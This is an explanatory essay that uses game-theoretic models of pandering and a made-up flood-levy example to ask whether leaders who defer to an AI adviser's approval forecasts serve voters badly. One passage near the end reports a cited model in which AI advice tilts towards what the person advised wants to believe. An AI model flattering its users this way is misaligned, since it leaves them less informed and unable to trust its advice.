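# Does deferring to AI forecasts of public approval turn responsiveness into pandering?

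## What separates responsiveness from pandering?

Policy is responsive when it moves in the same direction as public opinion, and most writers on democracy consider responsiveness a good quality in a government. Pandering is a term of criticism for choosing a popular policy despite having information that it is against voters' interests. The two can look the same from outside, since in both cases the government does what the public wanted.

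Leaders have always guessed what the public will like, with help from polls, party workers and letters. An AI system can now do some of the guessing. In 2023, Romania's government introduced an AI adviser called ION to report on what citizens were writing online. A leader could go further by asking such a system which policy the public will approve of most, then adopting it. Whether that would make government more representative depends on what "approve" means, when the approval is to come, and what elected representatives are for, a question people were already debating in the eighteenth century.

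Suppose a government has a budget surplus and faces an election in eighteen months. It can return the surplus as a tax rebate worth €200 a year to each household, which voters like. Or it can keep the surplus, charge each household a levy of €200 a year, and spend all the money on raising a river's banks, which voters like much less. The government has read its engineers' report on the flood risk, but most voters have not. The engineers estimate that a serious flood has a 4% chance of happening each year and would do €15,000 of damage to the average household, an expected loss of €600 a year that higher banks would prevent. On these made-up figures, the levy is the better policy for the average household, because it leaves the household €400 a year poorer than the rebate would but saves it €600 a year in expected damage.

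### Four things the public can want

Newspapers print approval of the leader more often than any other measure of opinion, but it isn't an opinion about any policy. The political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with eight US state legislators who wrote to constituents about their own positions on issues such as marijuana and the minimum wage. Chipman (2016) reports in *Political Machinations* that voters did not, on the whole, think less of a legislator who took a position they opposed. Broockman suggests that people may not care much about many of these issues. If so, a leader's approval can hold steady while the leader does things most people oppose.

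Current opinion on a policy is what people tell a pollster who asks whether they favour it, and their answers depend a good deal on the question. In September 2002 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans about invading Iraq, and 79% were in favour if other countries took part but only 38% if the United States had to go alone. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, compares those figures with what Democrats in Congress did a few weeks later, when President Bush wanted authority to act without the United Nations. The polls appeared to favour the Democrats who resisted him, yet a party strategist told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat in a tough race planned to vote for the president's resolution.

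Zaller's explanation is that the Democrats were reading a different kind of opinion. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key called it latent opinion: the view the public would hold later, after feeling a policy's effects or hearing an opponent's attacks. The Democrats expected Republicans to call them weak on Saddam Hussein and expected voters to agree. Nobody could observe that opinion in 2002, and the Democrats may have misjudged it. But opinion does change like this. In 1988 only 18% of Americans would have sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia from an attack by Iran. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, more than 75% were in favour of sending them. The people polled in 1988 couldn't work out in advance what they would think in a crisis. Zaller advises politicians who need to predict such changes to look at history as well as polls, though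 they may still get it wrong.

Serving voters' interests is also different from responding to their latent opinion. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Zaller thinks he may well have been right, but also that most citizens did not want a war in Vietnam, let alone the one they got. A politician can therefore read latent opinion correctly, act on it, and still produce an outcome that citizens would not have chosen.

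Serving people's interests is also difficult because those interests conflict. A household on a hill pays the flood levy and gets little for it. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, accept that a government can serve a majority at a minority's expense and still be representative. They also describe interests that people can only pursue together. Each person may prefer to skip a slightly risky vaccination so long as others get theirs, yet everyone may vote to make it compulsory. Flood banks pose a somewhat similar problem, since a householder can want them but tell a pollster that the levy is a bad idea, hoping that others will pay.

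All four can be placed in Manin and colleagues' account of how opinion becomes policy. People form preferences about policies by combining their interests with beliefs about what policies do. Politicians learn of these preferences through signals such as polls and votes, then adopt policies, and voters judge the outcomes. Manin and colleagues call the link between signals and policies responsiveness, and the link between interests and outcomes representation. A government can be very responsive and still represent people badly if their beliefs were wrong. Voters in the river towns, for example, want dry houses but ask for the rebate because they believe the old banks will hold.

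That gap makes pandering possible. Maskin and Tirole argue in *The Politician and the Judge* that an official who must win re-election may choose an action because it is popular and not because it is right, which some people would call "responsiveness". They distinguish two effects of elections. An election does good when it makes a self-serving official behave as the public would wish, but it can do harm when it makes a well-informed official carry out whatever the public currently believes to be best. Their formal model, like others of its kind, depends on what the official knows, and so does the definition of pandering. A leader who pays the rebate while honestly believing the old banks will hold has made a mistake but has not pandered. Nobody can therefore identify pandering from a poll and a policy alone.

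### Trustees, delegates and the voter of the next election

In November 1774, Bristol had just elected Edmund Burke to the British Parliament, and the city's other new member had told voters that they could bind their representatives with instructions. Burke disagreed in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which became the standard statement of the trustee view, that representatives should follow their own judgement of what is best. He conceded that the voters' will ought to prevail if government were a matter of will, but he thought lawmaking was a matter of reason. Instructions, he argued, settle a question before the debate, on the authority of people who may live three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He told the voters that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

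Burke's argument requires only that voters have missed the evidence, not that they are foolish. By the same argument, a leader who thinks the levy is right but pays the rebate to please people is already pandering, whether or not the river later floods.

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still shapes the subject, thought both sides were partly right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, she saw a paradox in representation, because voters must be present in a decision that somebody else really makes. She responded that representatives must act in the voters' interest and in a way that is responsive to the voters' wishes. Those wishes need not dictate what representatives do, but they must remain "potentially there and potentially relevant". So a government may pass the levy against the polls, but it may not keep defying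 public objections for years, on one issue after another.

The delegate view, that representatives should do what their constituents have asked for, is often unfairly treated as naive because Burke's argument against it is so famous. Binding instructions were common in the eighteenth century. Maskin and Tirole mention the deputies to the French Estates General and the American states before the 1787 Constitution. Constitution writers chose to abandon such instructions, but there is still a good case for them.

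The trustee view lets leaders decide what the voters' interests are, even though they have a stake in the answer. A corrupt or stubborn leader can appeal to independent judgement in the same words Burke used. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators' own ideology was by far the most important factor in whether they voted as their constituents would wish. When ideology conflicted with constituents' preferences, legislators went with ideology 72% of the time, and having a competitive seat made no difference. These findings don't show who was right about the laws in question. They do suggest that the judgement Burke wanted to protect is, much of the time, a set of views the legislator held before hearing any evidence, and that the threat of losing an election does little to correct it.

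A delegate can add that on many questions there is nothing for voters to be wrong about. No engineers' report could show that a majority has mistaken its own interest on the death penalty. Maskin and Tirole themselves distinguish technical questions, on which the public is less likely to pick the right policy, from familiar ones, in which they include most matters of basic values. A delegate can also object that relying on wise trustees looks too much like relying on luck. A dictator might happen to serve the people well, as Manin and colleagues observe, but democracy is supposed to produce this result systematically. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom they quote, considered the "continued responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens" a key characteristic of democracy.

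The practical objection that nobody can consult millions of people on every bill has also weakened. *The Perfect Politician* discusses Jamie Susskind's proposal for a "data democracy", in which a system would infer what citizens want from their everyday data. Votes are rare and carry little information, so anyone who sees elected politicians as a second-best substitute for direct democracy has reason to welcome the proposal. But Lechterman raises serious objections. What people click on and buy may reveal their vices better than their values, some preferences rest on ignorance or hatred, and a system that only measures preferences gives people no occasion to argue and change their minds. Disch (2011) questions whether preferences should be the standard at all, because they depend on context and representatives help to form them. Sometimes there may be no instruction to follow. Before the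 1991 Gulf War, by one count that Zaller cites, 28% of Americans were ready to "initiate war" and 65% to "use military force".

The delegate has a strong reply to this, which is to tell people what the engineers know and ask again. By this standard, a delegate would be pandering if they withheld the flood report and then cited the polls, but not if they obeyed an informed public that still preferred the rebate.

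Both views take voters' preferences as they stand at the time of the decision. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, identified another practice, which she called anticipatory representation. The leader tries to do what voters will approve of at the next election, regardless of promises made at the last one or current polls. Politicians who expect voters to judge them on results have good reason to do this. It works well if voters learn everything relevant in time, because they will then reward the policy that serves them. The leader can then raise the levy, endure a bad year, and still get credit at the next election.

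But if no flood comes within eighteen months, as is likely, voters will still be irritated about the levy at the next election, and a leader who serves those voters pays the rebate. By the anticipatory standard, that leader is doing the job properly, and pandering would mean following this month's poll even when doing so would displease voters on election day. By Burke's standard, and by the definition based on voters' interests, paying the rebate is still pandering. Mansbridge regards anticipatory representation as legitimate but does not think that predicting voters correctly is enough to make it good. Her tests mostly concern the quality of the discussion between leaders and voters before the election.

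### Asking a machine

An approval-maximizing adviser is an AI system that recommends whichever policy it predicts will win the most public approval. Leaders could rely on one to different degrees. A leader who relies on it lightly considers the forecast alongside other information, such as the engineers' report. Burke would not have objected to this, since he thought a representative should always seriously consider constituents' opinions. A leader who relies on it more heavily adopts its recommendation unless there is a good reason not to. This leader still weighs the merits, but the rebate is now the default and someone has to argue for the levy to replace it. At the far end is deference, which means adopting the recommendation without weighing it against any judgement of the policy.

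It is easy to imagine politicians going from using data to inform their decisions, as Susskind wanted, to only processing preferences. Lechterman points out that if this is their only role, a machine might do it more reliably.

A leader who defers to approval forecasts is neither a delegate nor a trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld's argument that this contrast conflates three separate matters: whose good a lawmaker aims at, whose judgement the lawmaker relies on, and how much the lawmaker responds to the prospect of re-election. A leader who defers may aim at everyone's good and care a great deal about re-election, but relies on a third party's judgement, whereas Burke required leaders to use their own. Nor is the leader following voters' instructions, because a prediction that people will approve of something is not a request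 from them to do it. On a strict reading of the definition, a leader who defers without ever opening the engineers' report also isn't pandering, because that leader has no information that the rebate is harmful, even though the towns still flood.

The adviser also needs a date. The forecast horizon is how long after the decision the predicted approval is to be measured, and it can reverse the recommendation. Suppose that, as long as no flood comes, 52% of voters would approve of the government if it paid the rebate and 44% if it raised the levy. After a flood, 30% would approve of the government that had paid the rebate, and 60% of the one whose new banks had held. Suppose too, for simplicity, that the banks work from the start and that voters don't forget. If F is the chance of at least one flood by the horizon, expected approval is 52 − 22F for the rebate and 44 + 16F for the levy. With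 a 4% chance of a flood each year, the adviser's forecasts come out like this:

| Forecast horizon | Chance of a flood by then | Approval after the rebate | Approval after the levy | Adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | about 0% | 52% | 44% | Rebate |
| Election, in 18 months | 6% | 51% | 45% | Rebate |
| 4 years | 15% | 49% | 46% | Rebate |
| 10 years | 34% | 45% | 49% | Levy |
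| 20 years | 56% | 40% | 53% | Levy |

The levy overtakes the rebate once F passes 8/38, or about 21%, which takes nearly six years. Other numbers would change the timing. But as long as voters give credit for the banks only after seeing them hold, the levy would still be the better policy for the average household from the first year, while the adviser would keep recommending the rebate through the next election and probably the one after.

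Politicians already face a version of this problem without software. Ken Shotts, a political economist at Stanford, told Chipman that newly elected leaders can adopt an unpopular but sound policy because the public has time to change its mind, and that the temptation to pander grows as the election approaches. An adviser with its horizon set to election day would build that pattern into its recommendations. If the horizon were ten years instead, the adviser would choose the levy. But there is a 66% chance that no flood comes in those ten years. In that case, the government that built the banks would end the decade less popular than if it had chosen the rebate, even though building them was the right decision.

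## When does an elected leader knowingly choose the wrong policy?

A leader who has read the engineers' report and still pays the rebate knows it is the wrong policy. Earl Warren seems to have been in a similar position in 1950, when he was running for re-election as governor of California against an opponent who campaigned on alleged Communist influence in the state. Warren championed the Levering Act, which required all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Only seven months earlier, he had denounced a plan to make the University of California's faculty sign loyalty oaths (Snyder, 2011). His later writings show that he knew the Act went against the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work. Polls at the time showed that the public was frightened and wanted anti-Communist laws.

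Warren's choice would be easy to explain if voters simply rewarded whoever gave them what they asked for. It is harder to explain why voters would punish a governor for overruling them if they care only about getting good policies and know that governors are better informed than they are and like to keep their jobs. Game theorists have given two main answers. Such voters may take the popular choice as a sign that the leader is competent, or that the leader wants the same things they do.

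### Trying to look competent

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts answered the question about competence in a 2001 paper that used Warren as an example. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, rebuilds and extends their model. The players are an incumbent, a challenger and one voter who represents the electorate. There are two terms of office with an election between them, and in each term one of two policies is right. Before seeing any results, the voter believes the popular policy is right with probability p, which is greater than one half. Politicians are either able or less able, and only they know which. An able politician always knows which policy is right, while a less able one has information that is sometimes wrong but more accurate than the voter's guess.

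In the first term, the incumbent looks at this information and chooses a policy. The voter sees the choice, may find out how it worked, and then votes. Whoever wins faces no further election and so follows their own information in the second term. Politicians in this model want policies to be right but get satisfaction from this only while they are in office, so they value re-election only as another chance to do good. Even under this generous assumption about their motives, some of them pander.

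This example returns to the rebate and the levy, with new made-up figures. The voter thinks there is a 60% chance that the rebate is right. Half of all politicians are able, and a less able one's information is right 65% of the time. If all leaders follow their information, an able leader chooses the rebate 60% of the time, because that is how often it is right. A less able leader chooses it only 53% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35), because they choose the levy by mistake more often than they choose the rebate by mistake. So a voter who sees the rebate should raise the chance that the leader is able from 50% to 53%, and a voter who sees the levy should lower it to 46%. This is weak evidence, but if the challenger is also 50% likely to be able, the voter has no better evidence and should re-elect the leader only after the rebate.

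Suppose a less able leader has information that favours the levy. Because the rebate started with a 60% chance of being right, this leader should think the levy has a 55% chance. Raising the levy therefore gives a 55% chance of success this term, followed by defeat. Paying the rebate gives a 45% chance of success this term, then a second term with a 65% chance of success. The leader will be tempted to pander unless a success next term is worth less than about a sixth of a success now.

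If every such leader gave in, though, only able leaders would ever raise the levy, and voters would re-elect anyone who did. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, less able leaders pander on about 15% of the occasions when their information favours the levy. At that rate voters can't learn anything about ability from either choice, and they re-elect leaders somewhat more often after the rebate, by just enough to leave the less able ones indifferent between the two.

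Able leaders never pander in this model, because they would be giving up a certain success now for the chance of one later. Only the leaders least sure of being right pander, which limits the damage. In the example, each act of pandering lowers the chance of getting the right policy by 11 percentage points.

Whether anyone is tempted depends on how the leader compares with the challenger. These are the ranges in the example, if the leader is 50% likely to be able and voters are equally likely to learn the outcome of either policy:

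| Chance that the challenger is able | What voters do | What a less able leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 46% | Re-elect the leader unless the policy proves wrong | Follows their information |
| 46% to 53% | Re-elect after the rebate unless it proves wrong, but after the levy only if it proves right | Sometimes panders, unless voters are likely to learn the outcome |
| 53% to 61% | Re-elect only if the policy proves right | Follows their information |
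| Above 61% | Elect the challenger whatever happens | Follows their information |

Pandering happens in close races. A leader with a comfortable lead can safely raise the levy, and one who is bound to lose has no reason to avoid it. The result is more surprising between 53% and 61%, where the leader is behind and only a visible success can help. The policy most likely to be right is then also the one most likely to win the election. Shotts uses the term "true leadership" for choosing the better policy against public opinion, Stanford GSB reports, but a trailing leader could do this purely out of ambition.

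In a close race, voters re-elect a leader who chose the popular policy unless events show it was wrong, but they re-elect one who chose the unpopular policy only if events show it was right. Shotts and Scott Ashworth call this an "asymmetric burden of proof" in a later model that Snyder describes. In the example, a leader who values both terms equally is no longer tempted to choose the wrong policy once voters have about a 76% chance of learning the outcome before the election. The chance of a flood in the eighteen months beforehand was 6%, far below that threshold.

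Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found the opposite temptation, which they called fake leadership. If voters are more likely to learn the outcome of the unpopular policy than of the popular one, a trailing leader who needs a visible success may choose the unpopular policy even when their own information suggests the popular one is better. The leader hopes that the information is wrong and that voters will mistake a lucky result for competence.

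On the figures above, this gamble is a bad one even if voters are certain to learn the levy's outcome and certain not to learn the rebate's. When a less able leader's information favours the rebate, the levy has only a 26% chance of being right. Fake leadership mainly tempts leaders who know hardly more than the voters do. If voters are 52% sure of the popular policy and the leader's information is right 55% of the time, the unpopular policy still has a 43% chance of being right when the information points the other way. Choosing it gives an expected 0.43 successes this term and 0.43 × 0.55 next term, or about 0.67 in total for a leader who values both terms equally. The popular policy gives 0.57 this term, followed by certain defeat.

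### What voters notice

In the models so far, voters learn about outcomes by chance, but real voters have to make an effort to find out. In a chapter with Alexander Hirsch, Devdariani lets the voter decide, after seeing the policy, whether to make that effort. A rational voter does so only if the answer might change her vote. If she plans to keep the leader, she is looking for a failure, which is more likely with the unpopular policy. If she plans to replace the leader, she is looking for a success, which is more likely with the popular one. Pandering can therefore help a leader who is ahead avoid scrutiny and a leader who is behind attract it. Leaders in this model still pander, but they never engage in fake leadership.

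If checking takes little effort, voters check whichever policy the leader chose, and leaders follow their information. If it takes a great deal of effort, voters never check, and leaders act as they would if checking were impossible. In between, voters check after only one of the policies, which can give a leader a new reason to pander. For example, a leader in the top row of the table, well ahead of the challenger, would follow their information if voters never checked. But if voters check only after the levy, the rebate guarantees re-election, whereas the levy leads to defeat whenever it turns out to be wrong. For a less able leader, the levy is wrong 45% of the time even when their information supports it.

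Whether partial checking does harm depends on how much worse the less able politicians are. If they are nearly as good as the able ones, partial checking reduces pandering. If they are much worse, it can cause or worsen pandering, sometimes so much that voters would be better off with no way of learning about results.

Voters also judge leaders by things that leaders don't control. In late 2014 Georgia's currency, the lari, fell sharply against the US dollar. Many Georgians earned lari but owed dollars, and the ruling party lost supporters, although an independent central bank was responsible for the exchange rate. In another chapter, Devdariani considers a leader who can foresee such a shock, while voters know only how well off they end up, not how much of that is due to policy.

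The leader panders when the shock is of middling size. If a moderately bad shock is coming, the leader would probably lose otherwise, so pandering is a gamble. Pandering before a moderately good shock is insurance, because a popular policy may get the leader re-elected even if it fails. If the shock is very large, the election is practically decided, and the leader may as well choose the policy that seems right. The leader also tries to get policy right when the shock is very small, because voters can then work out from their own circumstances whether the policy succeeded. When Devdariani compared this leader numerically with one who couldn't foresee the shock, foresight never made voters better off overall and sometimes made them worse off. A leader's skill at anticipating the public's mood therefore doesn't necessarily benefit the public, even when the leader also wants to get policy right.

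### Trying to look like an ally

In Maskin and Tirole's model, by contrast, every official knows which policy is right, but voters can't be sure whose side the official is on. A congruent official wants what informed voters would want, and π is the probability that an official is congruent. A non-congruent official always wants the other policy, perhaps to please an interest group. This is a simplification, and the results would be much the same if non-congruent officials merely disagreed with voters more often than congruent ones did.

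Officials have two motives. They want a legacy, so they get a benefit G from choosing their preferred policy themselves, and nothing if somebody else chooses it. They also enjoy being in office, which is worth R per term. If an official discounts the second term by a factor β, the office-holding motive is δ = β(G + R)/G, which is the value of a second term relative to the value of choosing the preferred policy now. An official with δ above 1 would give up that policy to stay in office. A modest desire for office can be enough, since with β at 0.9, δ exceeds 1 whenever R is more than a ninth of G.

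As before, there are two terms with an election between them, and the popular policy is right with probability p. Officials do as they like in the second term because they face no further election. We assume for now that voters learn nothing about the policy's results before they vote. Voters get one point for each term in which they get the right policy, for a maximum of 2.

If voters decide everything by referendum, they choose the popular policy both times and get 2p. An official who never faces an election, like an appointed judge, follows their own preference in both terms, and voters get 2π.

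An elected official with δ above 1 chooses the popular policy in the first term regardless of what they know, so that term is worth p. Good and bad officials act alike, so voters can't tell which kind they have. The second term is therefore worth π whether they keep the official or bring in a new one. The total, p + π, is halfway between the 2p from a referendum and the 2π from a judge, so one of those is better unless the two are equal.

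If the popular choice reveals nothing about an official, voters need some other reason to punish the unpopular one. Maskin and Tirole assume that some officials, however few, care so little about office that they always follow their own preferences. Only these officials would make an unpopular choice, and doing so suggests that they are non-congruent, because the popular policy is more likely to be the right one. Voters would therefore replace anyone who made an unpopular choice, and this threat is enough to make all the other officials pander.

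If δ is below 1, every official follows their own preference, so the first term is worth π. Voters again re-elect only officials who made the popular choice. With probability πp, the official is congruent and made the popular choice, so they stay in office and also choose correctly in the second term. With probability (1 − π)(1 − p), the official is non-congruent and made the popular choice, so they stay in office and choose wrongly in the second term. In all other cases, voters bring in a new official, who chooses correctly with probability π. The two terms together are worth π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

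With p at 0.6 and π at 0.7, the four arrangements compare like this:

| Who decides | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Official who never faces election | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Elected official, δ above 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Elected official, δ below 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.44 |

An election is worth having here if officials care more about policy than about their jobs, and does harm if they don't. Any benefit comes only from screening, in which voters use officials' records to keep good ones and remove bad ones, and the screening is crude. In the bottom row, voters dismiss 46% of officials, and 28 of every 46 they dismiss were on their side and had made the right choice. Voters still gain a little, because a replacement is 70% likely to be on their side, compared with 61% for the officials they dismiss. They would do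 better to decide policy by referendum, without officials, if their own first guess were right more than about 75% of the time.

The office-holding motive can differ from one decision to the next. A decision that will largely determine a leader's legacy, such as whether to go to war, has a larger G than usual, which makes δ smaller. An official with a β of 0.9 who values holding office as much as an ordinary policy success has a δ of 1.8 and will pander on ordinary decisions. On a decision with twice the usual G, δ falls to 0.9 and the official doesn't pander. Maskin and Tirole therefore think elected officials are better suited to great decisions than to small ones. By the same reasoning, a leader is more likely to pander over river banks than over a war, unless the leader expects to be remembered for the decision about the banks.

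If candidates have to keep their campaign promises, voters can choose between plans for the next term instead of judging character from one past decision. Promises make no difference in this model if candidates can break them freely. Even when promises are binding, candidates who will say anything to win all promise the popular policy, so voters get pandering in the second term as well as the first. But if candidates promise only what they want to do, about seven in ten will promise the right policy when π is 0.7. With enough candidates, voters can then identify the right policy by seeing which one more of them have promised.

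### If voters find out in time

All of this changes if voters may learn before the election whether the first policy was right. The feedback probability, q, is the chance that they do. We assume that voters who find out re-elect the official if and only if the policy was right.

Suppose a congruent official with δ above 1 knows that the levy is right, and voters who learn nothing treat the popular choice as a good sign. Raising the levy is worth 1 now plus δ if voters find out in time, which happens with probability q, so its expected value is 1 + δq. Paying the rebate is worth nothing now but keeps the job unless voters find out, so its expected value is δ(1 − q). The official panders if δ(1 − 2q) is more than 1. Once q reaches one half, no value of δ is large enough to make pandering worthwhile. If voters could learn about the river banks only from a flood, q is about 0.06 and everyone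 panders when δ is above 1.14.

Feedback also gives bad officials a reason to behave well. When δq is more than 1, the risk of exposure outweighs anything a non-congruent official could gain from choosing the wrong policy, so every official can be expected to choose the right one in the first term. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", because the official is trying to please future voters, who may know more than today's. It closely resembles Mansbridge's anticipatory representation, and when it works it is the best result in the model. With π at 0.7, voters get 1 + π, or 1.7 points. The drawback is that voters can't tell a bad official who chose the right policy in the first term from a good one, and the bad official will do as they please once re-elected.

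At moderate levels of feedback, congruent officials choose the right policy and non-congruent ones sometimes pretend to be congruent. If δ is 2 and q is 0.3, a non-congruent official who would prefer the levy when the rebate is right pays the rebate a third of the time. This pretence helps voters because the popular policy is right here. The total is about 1.51 points, which is better than under any arrangement without feedback.

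Officials who value office even more are harder to predict. With δ at 5 and q still at 0.3, the model has one equilibrium in which everyone panders, worth 1.3 points, and another in which everyone chooses the right policy, worth 1.7. The officials and the electorate are the same in both, but voters treat an official differently when they have learned nothing. In the pandering equilibrium, they always take the unpopular choice as a bad sign. In the other, they keep some officials and replace others, randomly enough that officials mainly fear exposure.

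### What officials bother to learn

The officials in Maskin and Tirole's basic model know the right policy without effort. In an extension, learning more than the public knows takes effort in each term. Suppose a congruent official values a policy success at 10, the effort reduces the official's payoff by 3, β is 0.9 and p is 0.6. Without the information, the official would choose the rebate and be right 60% of the time. The information changes the decision in the other 40% of cases, so it is worth 4 on average. An official who never faces election would make the effort, because 4 is more than 3.

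In the 40% of cases where the information is useful, an elected official who acts on it makes an unpopular choice and loses the next term. That term is worth 0.9 × (10 − 3), or 6.3, even if the official gets no pleasure from being in office. The expected loss is 0.4 × 6.3, or about 2.5, which exceeds the net gain of 1 from being informed, so the official doesn't read the engineers' report. This official has a δ of 0.9 and would not have pandered if the information had been free. Because of elections, a conscientious leader chooses to stay uninformed and gives voters the same rebate that a panderer would have given them.

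An elected official who isn't sure which policy is popular has reason to pay for polling if δ is above 1 and the polling is cheap enough. An AI forecast of approval would presumably cost even less. In the model, officials who never face election rightly spend nothing on polls, because polls don't improve policy. Elected officials therefore spend money on learning what people believe and too little on learning whether those beliefs are true. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions are better left to judges or appointed officials.

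They accept that their model may exaggerate the case against elected government, because it treats what the public believes as unrelated to finding the right answer. People who live beside the river know how often their cellars flood, and might know about a blocked culvert that the engineers have missed. A leader who asks them learns about the policy as well as their opinions. How wasteful it is to consult the public depends a good deal on how often people know things like this, which can't be determined from the model.

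### When the majority is right about itself

So far, pandering has meant giving voters something that is bad for them, but a leader can also do harm by giving a majority what it correctly believes is good for it. Suppose most households live on the hill and will never flood. They are right that the rebate suits them better, and the minority by the river is right to want the levy. Only the officials know how much the minority stands to lose, and therefore which policy is better for all the households combined.

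In Maskin and Tirole's version of this problem, x is the probability that the majority should get its way. The majority's preferred policy brings society as a whole a benefit B if it should, and a loss L if it shouldn't. Some officials always side with the majority, some always with the minority, and others weigh both fairly. A referendum always gives the majority what it wants. An elected official with δ above 1 does the same in the first term, even one who would prefer to be fair and knows that the minority's loss is far greater than the majority's gain.

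If δ is below 1, officials follow their own preferences, and the majority then votes out anyone who sided with the minority. This removes the minority's partisans, but also some fair officials, who sided with the minority because that was the fair choice. Elections can still be a reasonable compromise. Suppose L is four times B, and 40% of officials side with the majority, 20% side with the minority, and 40% are fair. An official who never faces election is then the best option when x is 0.7, an elected official with δ below 1 is best when x is 0.8 or 0.9, and a referendum is best when x is 0.97.

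Nobody can measure x for each new law, but a constitution may provide a rough signal of it. Maskin and Tirole suggest reading the US Constitution this way. If a decision touches a constitutional right, that suggests a minority may have a lot to lose, and the question goes to federal judges, who don't face election. Other questions stay with elected politicians. Households by a river seldom have a constitutional right to flood banks, so they would have to rely on those politicians.

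Most laws also need the agreement of many politicians. Gibbs (2023), in *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, models a legislature whose members each have some private evidence about the best policy and answer to their own constituents. They confer in private before choosing. A member may misrepresent their evidence to talk colleagues into the popular policy, a form of pandering that voters could not see. Gibbs finds that this temptation weakens as the group grows, because members share responsibility for the result and each has less to gain at the polls from a popular decision.

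## What changes when an AI forecasts approval and the leader defers to it?

Every politician in those models has some evidence about which policy is right and must decide whether to act on it. A leader who defers to an approval-maximizing adviser never faces that decision. None of the models includes such an adviser, so the calculations below are illustrations with made-up figures, not published results. They add an adviser to Maskin and Tirole's model and keep its voting rule, under which voters judge the leader on the policy's outcome if they learn it before the election, and on whether the policy was popular if they don't. Voters who knew about the adviser might abandon this rule, which would change some of the conclusions.

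### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

Let f be the probability that the adviser correctly identifies the popular policy. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of the public's, a leader who defers chooses the right policy with probability fp + (1 − f)(1 − p). The first term is the probability that the public is right and the adviser identifies the popular policy. The second is the probability that the public is wrong and the adviser mistakes the unpopular policy for the popular one.

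| How often the adviser identifies the popular policy (f) | Right policy if p = 0.6 | Right policy if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

If π is 0.7, an official who follows their own preference chooses the right policy 70% of the time. If the public favors the right policy 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a leader who defers to the forecast does worse than that official, even when the forecast is always correct. If p is 0.8, the leader who defers does better once the forecast's accuracy, f, exceeds about 0.83.

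Accurate forecasting helps more on questions where the public's first guess is more likely to be right. Raising f by ten points makes the right policy two points more likely when p is 0.6 and six points more likely when p is 0.8. The models rule out questions where the public's first guess is right only 40% of the time, but on such a question a perfect forecaster would lead to the right policy 40% of the time and a useless one 50%.

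The effect of deference also depends on who defers. When p is 0.6, deferring reduces how often a congruent official is right from 100% to 60%, and raises it from 0% to 60% for a non-congruent official. If seven in ten officials are congruent, voters lose 28 percentage points from the congruent officials and gain 18 from the non-congruent ones. When p is 0.8, they lose 14 and gain 24. Deference therefore works best as a restraint on non-congruent officials. But officials decide for themselves whether to defer, and a non-congruent official will do so only if staying in office matters more to them than pleasing an interest group.

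If a leader was going to pander anyway, a better forecast helps voters a little. Suppose party workers identify the popular policy 80% of the time and an AI system identifies it 95% of the time. Switching to the AI makes the leader three percentage points more likely to choose the right policy if the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right, and nine points more likely if it has an 80% chance.

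A government that had come to rely on its AI adviser might also keep deferring in its second term, when officials in Maskin and Tirole's model stop pandering because they no longer face re-election. With a perfect forecast, it would then give voters 2p points over the two terms, the same as a referendum in each. This is less than they would get from an official who panders only until re-election if p is 0.6 (1.2 points compared with 1.3), but more if p is 0.8 (1.6 compared with 1.5).

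Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that whether to delegate to an AI system should depend on its accuracy, how far its values differ from one's own, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. An approval-maximizing adviser may be very accurate, but only about approval. On any one question, p measures how well maximizing approval matches the voters' interests.

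Being able to compare many options makes no difference when there are only two policies. But an AI adviser could compare thousands of possible budgets, and the one with the highest predicted approval would tend to be one that voters overrate. Suppose an option's approval is the sum of its merit and the voters' error about it, and that the two vary independently along bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning option's lead in approval over the average option is then error. A wider search would still improve policy, but merit would rise only half as much as approval. If voters misjudge some options more than others, such as those with costs that stay hidden for years, a wide search is more likely to select one of the options they misjudge most.

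There is still a good argument for leaders to give public opinion some weight. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) considers two candidates who each have private evidence about the best policy. If both propose what their own evidence supports, voters do best to elect the one with the more extreme platform, because that candidate has the more striking evidence. But striking evidence tends to exaggerate, so voters would be better off if both candidates moved their platforms some way towards what the public already believed. This result doesn't support deference, because the candidates still have to use their own evidence.

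The value of f may also depend on who is asking. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI system whose objective combines accuracy with how well off the person it advises feels, so its advice tilts towards what that person would like to believe. Someone who understands this can correct for the predictable tilt but still learns less, because the advice varies less with the facts. People who are already better informed get better advice, so a leader who has stopped reading other reports may get worse forecasts.

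### When would the adviser recommend an unpopular policy?

An approval-maximizing adviser might recommend the levy if it predicted that voters would come to approve of it before the election. Suppose the adviser has the engineers' report and estimates that the levy is right with probability s. If the leader raises the levy, they win re-election only if voters learn that it was right, which has probability qs. If the leader pays the rebate, they lose only in that same case, so they win with probability 1 − qs. The adviser therefore recommends the levy only if qs is more than one half, that is, if s is more than 1/(2q).

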